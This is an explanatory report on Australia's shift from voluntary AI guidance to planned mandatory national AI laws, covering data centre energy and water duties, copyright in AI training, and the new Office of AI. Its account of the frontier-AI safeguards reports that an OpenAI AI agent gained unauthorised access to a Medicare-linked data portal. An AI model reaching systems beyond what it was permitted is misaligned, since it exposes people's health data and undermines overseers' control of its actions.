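# Australia's Office of AI and planned national AI laws (announced July 2026)

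## Australia's AI rules before July 2026 and how its laws are made

On 15 July 2026 Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, set up an Office of AI in his own department and promised mandatory national rules, the Australian Standards for AI, with legislation to follow in early 2027. The rules would cover the location, energy use and water use of large data centres, the conditions on which companies may train AI models in the country, and how much control writers, musicians and other creators keep over their work. The law firm White & Case, in its *Australian AI Update* (2026), described the announcement as a reversal. For nearly seven years the federal government had published voluntary guidance on AI and otherwise relied on general laws that also apply to AI, such as those on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination.

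### Voluntary principles and proposed guardrails

The guidance began with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, published in November 2019. Under its eight principles, AI systems should benefit people and the environment, respect human rights, treat people fairly, protect privacy and work reliably. People should know when an AI system significantly affects them and be able to challenge the outcome, and someone identifiable should be accountable for the outcome. The principles were voluntary. A bank that gave rejected applicants no way to contest an automated decision might have broken a law, but it faced no penalty under the principles.

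By September 2024 the department had decided that this was too weak. It published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), a set of ten practices, or "guardrails", for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It also released a proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), on making ten guardrails compulsory in high-risk settings. The department argued that Australia has rules for gene technology and nuclear technology that apply before the public is exposed to them, but few that apply to AI developers before their systems reach the public. It judged the existing regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, and reported an overwhelming view in public submissions that voluntary principles were no longer enough where the stakes were high.

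The guardrails would have required developers and organisations deploying their systems to test those systems, disclose how they work and take responsibility for managing the risks. They would not have applied to low-risk uses, such as optimising parcel delivery. The department offered three options for making the guardrails law: add them to existing laws one field at a time, pass a framework law and amend existing laws to match, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy.

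### How the government dropped the guardrails

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, disagreed. Its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (August 2025), recommended that the government first finish reviewing gaps in how existing laws cover AI, then fix them, and write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It also recommended pausing work on the guardrails until the reviews were complete. Announcing the report, the Commission estimated that AI would likely add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years, and Commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide AI rules could make Australia "fall behind the curve".

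The A$116 billion is an estimate of what AI may add to the economy, not of what the guardrails would have cost. The evidence on AI's benefits was also imprecise. Early studies put the ten-year gain in multifactor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) between 0.5% and 13%, and the Commission settled on a figure above 2.3%. The Commission's procedural point was harder to answer. Nobody had finished checking which harms existing law already covered, so nobody could say how much each guardrail would add to it.

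In October 2025 the department replaced its ten voluntary guardrails with the six voluntary practices in its *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). An organisation that follows them names someone accountable, understands the AI system's impacts, manages its risks, shares essential information, tests and monitors the system, and keeps a human in control. The same month the government ruled out a text and data mining exception, a copyright rule that would have let AI developers copy works for training without permission.

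The department's *National AI Plan* (2025) followed on 2 December. Under it, "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and each regulator handles the harms in its own field. Accounts differ on whether the plan dropped the mandatory guardrails or postponed them. *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) reported that Industry Minister Tim Ayres had described them as on hold for now. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, the legal academics Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) described a major reversal. The law firm MinterEllison told its clients in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that there would be no standalone AI Act and no mandatory guardrails. The Productivity Commission's final report, released a week after the plan, fits the view that the guardrails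 were dropped. It called them the government's "previous proposal" and cited them, along with the European Union's AI Act, as examples of what to avoid except as a last resort.

Goldenfein and colleagues also found a weakness in the plan's central premise of relying on existing law. That law has to be up to date for this approach to work, but the government had a long backlog of unfinished reforms in privacy, consumer protection, copyright and automated decisions by public agencies. The plan included no clear programme for completing them.

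It did come with one new body, the AI Safety Institute, which Ayres and Charlton had announced a week earlier in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. The institute tests new AI models, helps regulators and agencies respond to emerging harms, and takes part in international work on AI safety. It opened on 2 June 2026, as Digital Watch reported in *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. Its role is to advise the bodies that enforce the law. In a speech that the news service MLex (2026) carried in May, the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, said "our approach is not to create an AI regulator", but to make AI a core responsibility of every existing one. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, put the institute's budget at A$29.4 million over four years, or a little over A$7 million a year, compared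 with about A$11 million a year for Singapore's equivalent.

### Data centres, AI training and units of electricity

The plan imposed few requirements on AI companies, but it aimed to attract the data centres they need. A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power, cooling and network links to keep them running day and night. Data centres store files, stream video, run business software and, increasingly, do the computing for AI. Australia has more than 250, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that between 2023 and 2025 companies announced Australian projects that could grow to more than A$100 billion.

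Some of these facilities belong to one very large cloud company ("hyperscale" centres), while in others many customers rent space for their own machines ("co-location" centres). The difference matters for any rule because the owner of a co-location building does not own the computers inside or decide what they do.

AI training is the computation in which a model learns. Software feeds the model vast amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. For the largest models, this occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Answering customers' questions with the finished model also takes computing power, but it is a separate activity. Because no customer is waiting for a response during training, a company can train a model almost anywhere that has electricity and chips, including a country far from the model's eventual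 users.

Two units come up often in the debate over data centres. A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a machine or building uses electricity; 500 ordinary kettles boiling at once use about one megawatt. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, and is about what those kettles would use in an hour. A data centre that draws 100 MW continuously uses 876,000 MWh in a year.

According to the National AI Plan, data centres used around 4 terawatt-hours from the main eastern and southern grid in 2024, about 2% of its supply. That is an average of roughly 455 MW, so a 100 MW site running at full capacity all year would add more than a fifth to the 2024 total. The market operator was planning for data centre demand to triple by 2030.

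A data centre could pay for a solar farm that generates as many megawatt-hours over a year as the centre consumes, and still rely on other power stations every night. Under a rule based only on annual energy, the solar farm would fully offset the centre's consumption, but the grid would still need enough megawatts to supply the centre after dark.

### The Data Centre Expectations of March 2026

The plan had promised national principles for data centres. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published them on 23 March 2026 as *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), or Data Centre Expectations. They apply to new or expanded developments, but not to small "edge" sites or server rooms on firms' own premises.

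| Heading | What the government asked of developers |
|---|---|
| National interest | Protect sensitive data, prepare for disruptions, deal openly with local communities |
| Energy transition | Secure new clean generation or storage to offset demand, pay a share of grid costs, use power efficiently, be ready to cut use at peak times |
| Water | Use efficient cooling and, where possible, non-drinking water; pay a share of water infrastructure; report water use |
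| Skills and workforce | Create secure, well-paid jobs and invest in apprenticeships and other training |
| Research and local capability | Give Australian start-ups, researchers and non-profits computing on favourable terms; place engineers in Australia; invest in local supply chains |

The energy heading is the most demanding, and most of the July promises on power and water have a precursor in this table. But the Expectations were not binding, and the department wrote that they do not alter any obligation under Australian law. The only consequence it attached was that Commonwealth officials would give priority to the proposals that matched the Expectations most closely, and no priority to energy-intensive proposals that fell short. The law firm HWL Ebsworth, in *Australia's new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag*, therefore treated them as a factor in federal priorities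 without legal force.

Suppose a developer wants to build a data centre on industrial land in Sydney, cool it with drinking water and buy no new power supply. If the project needs a Commonwealth assessment, for instance under federal environmental law, the developer may wait longer for a decision, but officials must still apply the same law as before. If the project needs only state planning consent and a grid connection, the Expectations don't affect it unless the state has chosen to copy them.

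The wording would also have been hard to enforce. It gives no formula for "their share" of grid costs, no test for "where possible", and no megawatt threshold at which the duties begin, all of which would have to be settled before there could be a penalty.

Ministers nonetheless presented the Expectations as firm. In his *Speech to AFR AI Summit* on 2 June 2026, Charlton called them "tough, clear expectations" and responded to developers who thought they threatened investment. He argued that the industry needed public trust, and would soon lose its permission to build if it raised household power bills. A survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, had found that only 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Charlton's argument supports making developers comply, and six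 weeks later the government promised to do so by law.

### From a speech to a law

A promise becomes a binding rule only after several steps, which commentary on the July plan often conflates. For example, when a Prime Minister announces in a speech that data centres will have to pay for their own grid connections, he is stating an intention. No company has to do anything yet, and he or a successor can change course.

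He may then take it to National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets the six state premiers and the chief ministers of the two mainland territories. An agreement there is a political commitment with no legal force by itself, and any government that needs a new law to carry out its part must still pass that law through its own parliament.

A bill is a draft law. Both chambers of the federal Parliament, the House of Representatives and the Senate, must pass it in the same words, and either can amend or reject it. The bill becomes an Act when the Governor-General, who represents the monarch, gives assent. Any duty the Act places on companies is binding from the Act's starting date, and courts can enforce it.

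The government's plans are most vulnerable in the Senate, where Albanese's Labor Party lacks a majority and needs votes from the conservative Coalition, the Greens or other senators. In December 2025, the Coalition and the Greens disagreed over the absence of an AI Act from the National AI Plan. Johnson reported that the Coalition's Alex Hawke thought this was the only good thing in the plan, while the Greens' David Shoebridge said that ruling out an AI Act showed a basic failure to understand the technology.

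An Act often leaves the detail to regulations, which the government makes under a power in the Act without Parliament passing another bill. Regulations are as binding as an Act, but either chamber can disallow them. For example, Parliament might impose the connection duty in an Act and let ministers set the megawatt threshold by regulation. Companies would then know about the duty well before they knew whether it applied to them.

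### What the Commonwealth controls and what the states control

Australia is a federation, and its Constitution lists the subjects on which the national government, the Commonwealth, may make laws. The list includes copyright, taxation, communications, trade with other countries and between states, and trading and financial corporations. Land-use planning, water supply and electricity are not listed as subjects in their own right, so the states have mostly run them, and local councils act under powers that the states give them. If a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails.

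The Commonwealth can therefore settle copyright in AI training by itself. Data centres are harder for it to handle alone. Their operators are nearly all corporations, which gives the Commonwealth a basis for legislating, but a single project may need planning consent from a state or council, a connection from a network company, water from a utility and sometimes federal approval. The law firm Holding Redlich, in *New National Interest Framework For Data Centres And AI Infrastructure In Australia* (2026), identified the number of government bodies involved as a practical burden on developers.

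Before July, ministers had already taken the energy part of the Expectations to the council of federal, state and territory energy ministers. Charlton said in June that the "overwhelming majority" of states there backed three principles: data centres should pay for their grid infrastructure, offset their demand with new generation and firming (storage or power stations that can run when wind and sun fall short), and offer to cut their use when the grid needs it. The governments were still working out how to put the principles into practice.

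## What Albanese announced on 15 July 2026 and the steps towards a law

State and federal energy ministers were still working out the details when Prime Minister Albanese announced that the Commonwealth would legislate. In his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, given at the University of Sydney on 15 July, he promised to turn the Data Centre Expectations into a single framework that was "clear, consistent and mandatory". He argued that AI companies need Australian land and energy, so the government can set terms while they are still asking for both. He said it would be too late to reopen negotiations once companies had "built whatever they want, wherever they want".

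Most of the detail concerned electricity. The next generation of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, by committing money or signing a long-term purchase contract so that a new power plant gets built. They would pay their full share of grid connection costs and be "net-generators", putting at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. They would also build new renewable generation and firming, minimise their water use, and pay for any extra water infrastructure they need. On copyright, Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, including over the price, and he called anything less theft.

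### The status of each commitment

Only one of these commitments took effect that day. The others depended on Parliament, the states or decisions the government had yet to make.

| Commitment | Status on 15 July | What it still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department | Done that day | No legislation |
| Duties on large data centres: power supply, grid costs, water | Intended legislation | A bill, a size threshold and a way to measure compliance |
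| Creators' ownership and control of work used in AI training | Intended legislation, with no model chosen | A decision on licensing, then possibly a bill |
| Suitable locations and faster approvals | Cooperation to be sought | Agreement from states and territories |
| Secure jobs, more AI development in Australia, less dependence on foreign technology | Aspiration | Specific measures, targets and dates |

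The Office of AI began on 15 July, according to *Office of AI*, a page on the website of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). Albanese did not need to ask Parliament because the office is a unit in his own department. The office's main job is to design the new standards and get them legislated. On 16 July, Opposition Leader Angus Taylor complained that all Albanese had done in practical terms was create "an office in an office", as Rintoul reported in *Anthony Albanese's artificial intelligence pivot to aggressive government regulation*. Taylor's description of what had changed by then was about right.

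It is less clear whether the copyright commitment will require a new law. Albanese said "our laws will spell that out, plain as day", which sounds like a promise of legislation, but the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, was still consulting on how creators should be paid. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres*, listed three models under consideration, including the existing system of voluntary licences. Choosing that model might not require any change to the Copyright Act. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, told clients that consultation was continuing on whether creators' rights needed further legislation.

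Location fits partly in two rows of the table. Albanese promised "clear rules" on where large data centres are built, then acknowledged that every level of government has overlapping powers over location, energy and water. A federal Act could impose some conditions on a site, but the faster approvals he offered investors would depend heavily on state planning departments and local councils.

He also listed work ministers had already begun, including talks with unions and employers about AI in the workplace, discussions about AI in schools, and the design of a "digital duty of care" for technology companies. The Office of AI would bring this work together. He made no new legal commitments on any of it in the speech.

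### Differences between the speech and the media release

The same day, the government issued a media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, also titled *AI in Australia's interests*. The release states that large data centres must underwrite "their own new power supply", but unlike the speech, it does not mention net-generators or renewable energy. It also includes a duty missing from the speech, to reduce power use when the grid needs it.

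Two imaginary data centres each draw 100 MW all year, and so use 876,000 MWh. The first one's owner signs a contract that gets a gas-fired power station built to supply half that amount. The owner could argue that this underwrites new supply, as the release requires, but the data centre is not a net-generator and the owner has built no renewables. The second one's owner pays for wind farms and batteries that put 900,000 MWh a year into the grid, but refuses to cut the data centre's use during a heatwave when supply is short. The second data centre passes the speech's energy test but fails the release's flexibility requirement.

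One law could contain both the net-generator test and the demand flexibility duty. Lawyers at Clayton Utz read the government's position that way in August, when *Nine governments, one rulebook* (Mansour, Webb and colleagues, 2026) listed the two side by side. The promise of renewable generation looked less secure, because the paper also reported that the Commonwealth had agreed to a more "energy-agnostic" approach at the request of Queensland and the Northern Territory, only six weeks after the speech.

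Several smaller differences could also affect what the bill contains:

- **Existing data centres:** Albanese applied the power duties to the "next generation" of large centres. The release refers simply to large data centres, which could include those already running.
- **Price:** The speech gives artists control over the price of their work. The release mentions ownership and control, but not price.
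- **AI training:** The release promises a regulatory framework for "large data centres and AI training". In the speech, Albanese discussed training only in connection with copyright.
- **Timing:** Albanese said he would aim to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027. In the release, the ministers expected the standards to be "legislated" by then. If the government introduced a bill in March and the Senate passed it in June, it would have kept to the first timetable and missed the second.

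### Why the announcement came in July

Charlton had already indicated on 10 July that the government was considering new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a summary on the independent MP's website. The date of the speech also suited the Prime Minister's Labor Party, which was to hold its national conference in Adelaide from 23 to 25 July, with about 3,000 delegates. Rintoul reported that union officials planned to lobby there for tight controls on AI and protections for workers.

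Labor's draft platform, the policy statement delegates would vote on, already partly adopted the unions' position. Gilbert + Tobin described a proposal for employers and workers to "co-design" the introduction of AI, with employers expected to consult staff on changes that affected their jobs. The Nightly's *Labor national conference will discuss AI at annual three-day event in Adelaide* reported that the draft also promised to consider an expert panel to advise the national workplace tribunal on AI. Business groups warned that co-design would make AI harder to introduce.

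Several observers connected the speech with the conference. The news site Capital Brief judged that about three fifths of the speech responded to the unions and the rest was split between courting investors and calming the creative and media industries. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia, in *Australian Prime Minister Albanese Seeks To Legislate AI Standards*, told clients that Albanese partly wanted to control the agenda before delegates met. The dates fit these outsiders' interpretations of his motives well, but the content fits less well because Albanese offered unions no new workplace law. He said only that the employment minister was talking to employers, workers and unions.

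There was little open conflict over AI at the conference. Delegates unanimously backed a national task force to build awareness of AI's risks and opportunities, as Brown reported in *'That's not true'*. The motion expressed party policy, and the government would still have to decide to create the task force.

Creators and AI companies were also pressing the government, mostly over copyright. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, wanted to make Australia its second-largest location for AI training. According to Gilbert + Tobin, it reportedly planned to spend up to US$15 billion on 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity. At full use, that capacity would draw about three times the average power used in 2024 by all the data centres on the main eastern and southern grid. Treasury briefing notes, first reported by *The Australian*, recorded Anthropic's position that such investment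 was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings".

AI companies had proposed paying into a fund for musicians and artists in return for a copyright exemption. Groups representing songwriters, screenwriters and other creators rejected the idea, and the Australian Writers' Guild called it "corporate welfare". Such a fund is hard to reconcile with Albanese's promise that artists would control the price of their work, because a company could pay a single sum and use a novel whose author had never agreed to the amount.

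He was much less specific about what should replace it. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) reported on the morning of the speech that he would give no details of changes to copyright law and would argue that clear rules and faster approvals would attract investors. Creators therefore got a strong statement of principle, but Anthropic still did not know whose permission it would need or how to get it.

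### The calendar from July to December

Five days after the speech, on 20 July, six ministers published the consumer safety plans that the release had promised. Wells, Rishworth and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, set out five areas of work. They promised legislation in only one of them, a digital duty of care that would require AI companies to build in safety and act early against potential harm. In the other four areas they would:

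- consult on a second round of privacy reform
- pursue AI safety at work through a forum of government, employers and unions
- examine consumer law on "surveillance pricing", where a shop uses personal data to set prices, and on AI agents that shop for people
- develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

These plans run alongside the Australian Standards for AI and have their own lead ministers, so a delay to the data centre bill would not necessarily delay them.

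On 20 August both houses of Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary committee of members and senators. According to *Joint Statement* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026), the Coalition had proposed the committee and the government agreed. The committee's subjects included copyright, national security, jobs and whether existing laws were adequate. It could take evidence and make recommendations, but it could not make law. Submissions closed on 14 September, and Baker McKenzie gave the reporting deadline as 30 November. A petition hosted by the campaign group GetUp objected that the public had little more than three weeks to address 14 terms of reference, and speculated that the major parties had already decided the findings. The timetable was tight, but the petition offered no evidence that the findings had been decided.

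National Cabinet met on 26 August and agreed in a joint statement that the energy, water and land-use impacts of large data centres "need to be managed". The Commonwealth would work with the states on mandatory standards, and intended to legislate in early 2027, "including conditions associated with delivering AI training". Mansour and colleagues called this a commitment shared by nine governments. That is a generous reading of the statement, which committed governments to developing standards together but set no figures. W.Media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026) emphasised that it was still unsettled where data centres would get their energy.

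PM&C then consulted the public, releasing its consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), in September and taking submissions from 18 September to 9 October. The consultation notice, *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure*, lists the topics as energy, water, project locations and community engagement, effects on infrastructure and communities, skills, and the thresholds at which requirements would apply. It does not list copyright, although its title mentions AI training.

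A consultation like this lets people try to influence a proposal before the government drafts its bill. A council near a proposed data centre, for example, could argue that the centre should use recycled water. The department said it would consider submissions alongside its meetings with selected groups and its work with the states, and that the results would inform advice to government, but it did not promise to adopt any suggestion. If the council also wanted to address the parliamentary committee, it would have had to write two submissions in about seven weeks.

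### New safety rules and the 2027 bill

During the consultation, the government was also dealing with a security breach. OpenAI disclosed in September that one of its AI agents had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The committee wrote to Albanese with early advice on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies, and early access to new models for security agencies as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.

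On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for companies developing frontier AI (the most capable models) and a regulator to enforce them. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. The regulator would be able to enforce significant penalties. This considerably expanded the planned legislation. In July, Albanese had promised duties for data centres and protection for creators, and had said it was not his goal to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk".

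The committee published its final report by 24 November, ahead of its deadline. It made more than 40 recommendations, and Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* noted that none was yet law. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee supported national standards on how data centres affect energy and water, and conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia. Its support may help the government find votes in the Senate because Coalition politicians sat on the committee, but supporting national standards in general does not commit them to a particular bill.

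Mills (2026) wrote that legislation to create the regulator was expected in early 2027, although some headlines, including that article's own, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, suggested that the obligations were already mandatory. By early December, the government had published no draft bill for either the regulator or the Australian Standards for AI, and had announced no change to the early 2027 date. The government could cover both in one bill or introduce them separately.

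## The Office of AI: what it does and where it sits

PM&C gives the Office of AI three tasks: to coordinate federal agencies, to "design and legislate" the Australian Standards for AI, and to "unlock AI training in Australia". Although PM&C says "legislate", the office can only prepare a law for Parliament to pass.

PM&C doesn't explain what "unlocking" AI training would involve. A company that wants to train large models in Australia needs land, power and a lawful way to use copyrighted work, so the phrase could mean faster approvals, new copyright licences or both. When Albanese introduced the office in his July speech, he said it would coordinate the design of the standards and bring together the work of other ministers, but he didn't mention this task. The task makes the office responsible for promoting the industry as well as writing its rules. The government had already begun courting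 developers. Computer Weekly's *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework* noted that Anthropic had signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in April about possible operations in Australia.

The office is separate from the New South Wales government's Office for AI. iTnews' *NSW Office for AI appoints its first director* profiled the state office's first director.

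### People, money and published work

Fergus Hanson heads the office. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *PM&C Organisation Chart* (2026), dated 3 August, lists one other senior official there, Peter Good, and gives only his rank, assistant secretary. It lists four senior officials for the department's Fuel Supply Taskforce. The chart covers only senior posts, so Hanson may have many more staff than it shows.

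The chart, the office's web page and the July announcement all omit the office's staff numbers and budget, so it's hard to judge whether it can work on energy, water and copyright rules at the same time or has to rely on experts in other departments. By contrast, the National AI Plan committed about A$30 million to the AI Safety Institute, Computer Weekly reported.

In July, the office's web page had headings for news and resources but nothing under either. PM&C has since published two documents relevant to the office's work: the consultation paper in September and, on 10 November, 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the OpenAI breach. The government accepted all 18 but had not released the full review by that date. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Albanese suggested the full review was withheld for national security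 reasons.

### Coordinating, regulating and testing

The Office of AI is a coordinating unit in a central department. Its job is to get other departments to agree on a policy and keep to a timetable. It can ask a minister's officials for advice by a set date and tell the Prime Minister if they don't provide it, but it can't give companies binding orders.

A statutory regulator gets its powers from an Act. Depending on the Act, it may be able to demand documents, order a company to change its conduct or ask a court to impose a fine. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is a statutory regulator. It has taken the messaging service Telegram to the Federal Court, alleging that Telegram failed to meet its duties to detect and remove pro-terror material, according to a case note listed with Dundas Lawyers' *Office of AI announced by Federal Government*. The Office of AI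 could not bring a case like that. The law firm hoped the office wouldn't burden businesses with requirements such as registering with it, and nothing announced in July gave it a register or the power to create one.

The AI Safety Institute measures what AI systems can do and how they fail. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science* describes joint tests with other countries, including tests of whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud, and agreements to work with leading AI developers on safety. The institute also advises regulators on whether AI companies are complying with Australian law, according to the department's *Keep Australians safe*. If it found that a model helped users break into bank accounts, it could warn the government and the relevant regulator, but it could not impose a penalty itself.

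The industry department is an ordinary policy department and fits none of these descriptions. It wrote the Data Centre Expectations and houses the institute, which Ayres said would "operate from my department". The institute may give advice that is independent of AI companies, but it answers to a minister whose job includes attracting them. In the July media release, Ayres spoke of "securing critical AI investments here".

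Dundas Lawyers pointed out in July that the government had yet to explain how the office and the institute would relate to each other. The plan of 10 November partly answered this by assigning independent assessments of AI models to the institute and enforcement to the new regulator. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the two would work together on technical oversight. The office would contribute mainly by designing the standards that the regulator is to enforce.

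This division of work is sensible, but it gives the institute more to do than its original role did. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that the review had asked the institute to consider what capacity it needs for research and for evaluating models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wanted the government to set capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked where those people were in the plan.

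### The subjects that other ministers keep

In his July speech, Albanese named the ministers already handling parts of AI policy. The Office of AI brings their work together without taking it over.

| Subject | Who keeps it | Work under way in July |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Minister for Climate Change and Energy | Talks with state and territory ministers and energy market bodies |
| Copyright | Attorney-General | Consultation on protecting artists when companies train AI |
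| Workplace | Minister for Employment | Talks with employers, workers and unions |
| Online safety | Communications Minister | Design of the digital duty of care |
| Productivity | Treasurer | AI's part in the government's productivity agenda |
| Schools | Education Minister | Talks with state and territory ministers |
| National security | Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Home Affairs | Work with security agencies and allied countries |
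| Industry policy | Ayres and Charlton | Work with the office on the standards |

If, for example, the Attorney-General wanted every author to be able to refuse to let their work be used for AI training, while the industry minister wanted a single licence covering all authors, Hanson's staff could set out the options, find out what each would cost and push for a decision before the bill was due. But the decision would be up to the ministers and, if they couldn't agree, the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

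Albanese's list has no minister for water, although he promised water rules in the same speech. The states run most water supply, so the office will have to get much of its water expertise from outside the federal government.

### The case for a place beside the Prime Minister

Albanese argued that AI affects every minister's work and the government had so far dealt with it issue by issue. He compared the new office with the coordinated approaches earlier governments took to civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s.

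Several researchers agreed with him about the office's location. Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Sydney's *Experts respond to PM's AI in Australia's interests address* (2026), thought the location should give the office the reach to coordinate policy across government. In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of comments from academics, the AI governance researcher Rebecca Johnson called it "the right move". She said responsibility for AI was scattered across regulators, institutes, plans and voluntary frameworks, and that someone had to be accountable for all of it.

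PM&C has an advantage in settling disagreements between departments. The industry department can ask the energy department to change a policy, but the two have equal standing, so a dispute between them can last for months. A request from PM&C is harder to ignore because it advises the prime minister, who chairs Cabinet. Its secretary, Steven Kennedy, is the country's most senior public servant, as Middleton (2026) noted in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*. PM&C also has a team for relations with the states, and the data centre rules depend on the states' cooperation.

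The office could also help investors. A company planning a large AI training site currently has to ask different ministers and governments about power, water, planning and copyright. Niloufer Selvadurai, a professor of technology law, told Scimex that technology companies look for regulatory certainty and predictable approvals as well as tax incentives. An office that tracks the status of every decision could give investors one place to start, even if it couldn't approve anything itself.

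The OpenAI breach showed that a large AI company with something urgent to report still had no obvious person in government to call. OpenAI notified the government through a public mailbox on 10 September, EconoTimes reported, and Services Australia, which runs the affected data portal, told the national cyber security centre five days later. The Office of AI was eight weeks old at the time, and handling incidents was not among its stated tasks, so the delay isn't evidence that it failed at its job.

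### The case against

The simplest objection to the office is that it has no legal powers. Johnson, who supported its location, said it would also need "teeth", meaning enforceable requirements and consequences when systems fail. That is a fair comment on the whole plan but a weaker objection to the office itself, because someone has to write the rules before anyone can enforce them, and the body that writes them need not be the one that enforces them.

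The office's lack of independence is a more serious problem. Hanson's staff work for the Prime Minister's department and cannot publicly contradict government policy the way an independent commission can. If their analysis showed that a promised investment would raise power prices, ministers could withhold it. Deanna D'Alessandro, who directs the Net Zero Institute at the University of Sydney, supported the office but told Scimex that national policy needed a strong, independent evidence base. Universities, the Productivity Commission and parliamentary committees can supply some of that evidence, but none can make the office publish its own analysis.

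The office also depends on one leader's attention. Capital Brief's *Anthony Albanese to create new ‘Office of AI’ under his department's control* described the change as the Prime Minister bringing AI coordination under his own control. Other departments have reason to cooperate while he cares about AI. If a crisis takes up his time, Hanson will have less influence in the same job. A later Prime Minister could close the office without asking Parliament, just as Albanese opened it, whereas abolishing a regulator created by an Act would normally take another Act. Opposition Leader Angus Taylor has already dismissed the office.

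The office has to both attract AI training to Australia and design the conditions on it. Daswin De Silva, a data analytics professor at La Trobe University, told Scimex that the economic, social, security and environmental issues the government had put under one office conflict with each other. As an example, he said the public distrusts data centres and the use of people's work in AI training, but there is money to be made from building the centres.

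The government has recognised a similar tension among its own staff. Agencies have a chief AI officer, who promotes the use of AI, and an "accountable official", who monitors its risks. According to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline*, smaller agencies could give both jobs to one person, but the government preferred to keep them apart. The Department of Finance told people who held both jobs to "manage any tensions arising from being both advocate and guardian".

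The comparison with an accountable official is imperfect because that official monitors systems already in use, while the Office of AI is helping to choose a policy. Any government making that choice has to weigh investment against its drawbacks, and moving the promotion of AI to another department would only delay that debate until the policy reached Cabinet. Combining promotion with regulation is more dangerous once the rules exist, and an official who spent two years persuading a company to build in Australia should not then decide whether to fine it.

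Australia's Office of AI lacks the powers of the European Union's AI Office, so a company that ignores the Australian office risks losing only the government's goodwill. Under the EU's AI Act, the EU office can evaluate general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand information from their developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU office is part of the Commission and, like Australia's, has the job of encouraging AI development, so it isn't fully independent either.

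### Who would act if a company broke a water rule?

Suppose the 2027 law limits how much drinking water a large data centre may use for cooling. During a hot January, a centre in western Sydney uses twice its limit. A resident notices that the local reservoir is low and complains to the Office of AI.

Hanson's staff could pass the complaint on, ask the water utility for its figures and brief the Prime Minister. Under their current powers, they could not enter the site, make the company hand over its meter readings or order it to stop. The AI Safety Institute could not help because its job is to test AI systems. The regulator announced in November might not be able to act either, because the duties Albanese described for it concern the safety and security of frontier AI companies, and the owner of a data centre may only rent space to such a company.

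The bill therefore has to name an enforcer. It could extend the new regulator's powers to data centres, choose an existing federal agency or, if the states agree, rely on their water and planning authorities. The July release promised a streamlined process for verifying compliance with "energy, water, safety and other requirements", which suggests a single point of contact, but it did not specify who would enforce those requirements.

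The strength of the arguments about the office would depend on who enforced the limit. If state authorities did, the office's place beside the Prime Minister would help it get premiers to agree, well before January, on who reads the meters and who pays for inspectors. If an independent federal regulator did, it could fine the company while the office was trying to persuade the company to expand. The conflict between promotion and regulation would be sharpest if the Act left penalties to a minister, who could take advice from the office before deciding whether to punish an investor the office had helped to attract.

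## What the Australian Standards for AI are, and what they leave out

The Australian Standards for AI are binding rules that the government plans to put into federal law. PM&C's September consultation paper divides them into duties on large data centres and conditions on AI training in Australia. The data centre duties cover energy, water, costs to consumers, local engagement and skills. The training conditions cover security and safety, investment in local research and capability, and support for writers, musicians, artists and journalists. Since August the standards have also been called "national AI laws", though the paper's proposals are much narrower than that name implies.

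### Other standards and guardrails

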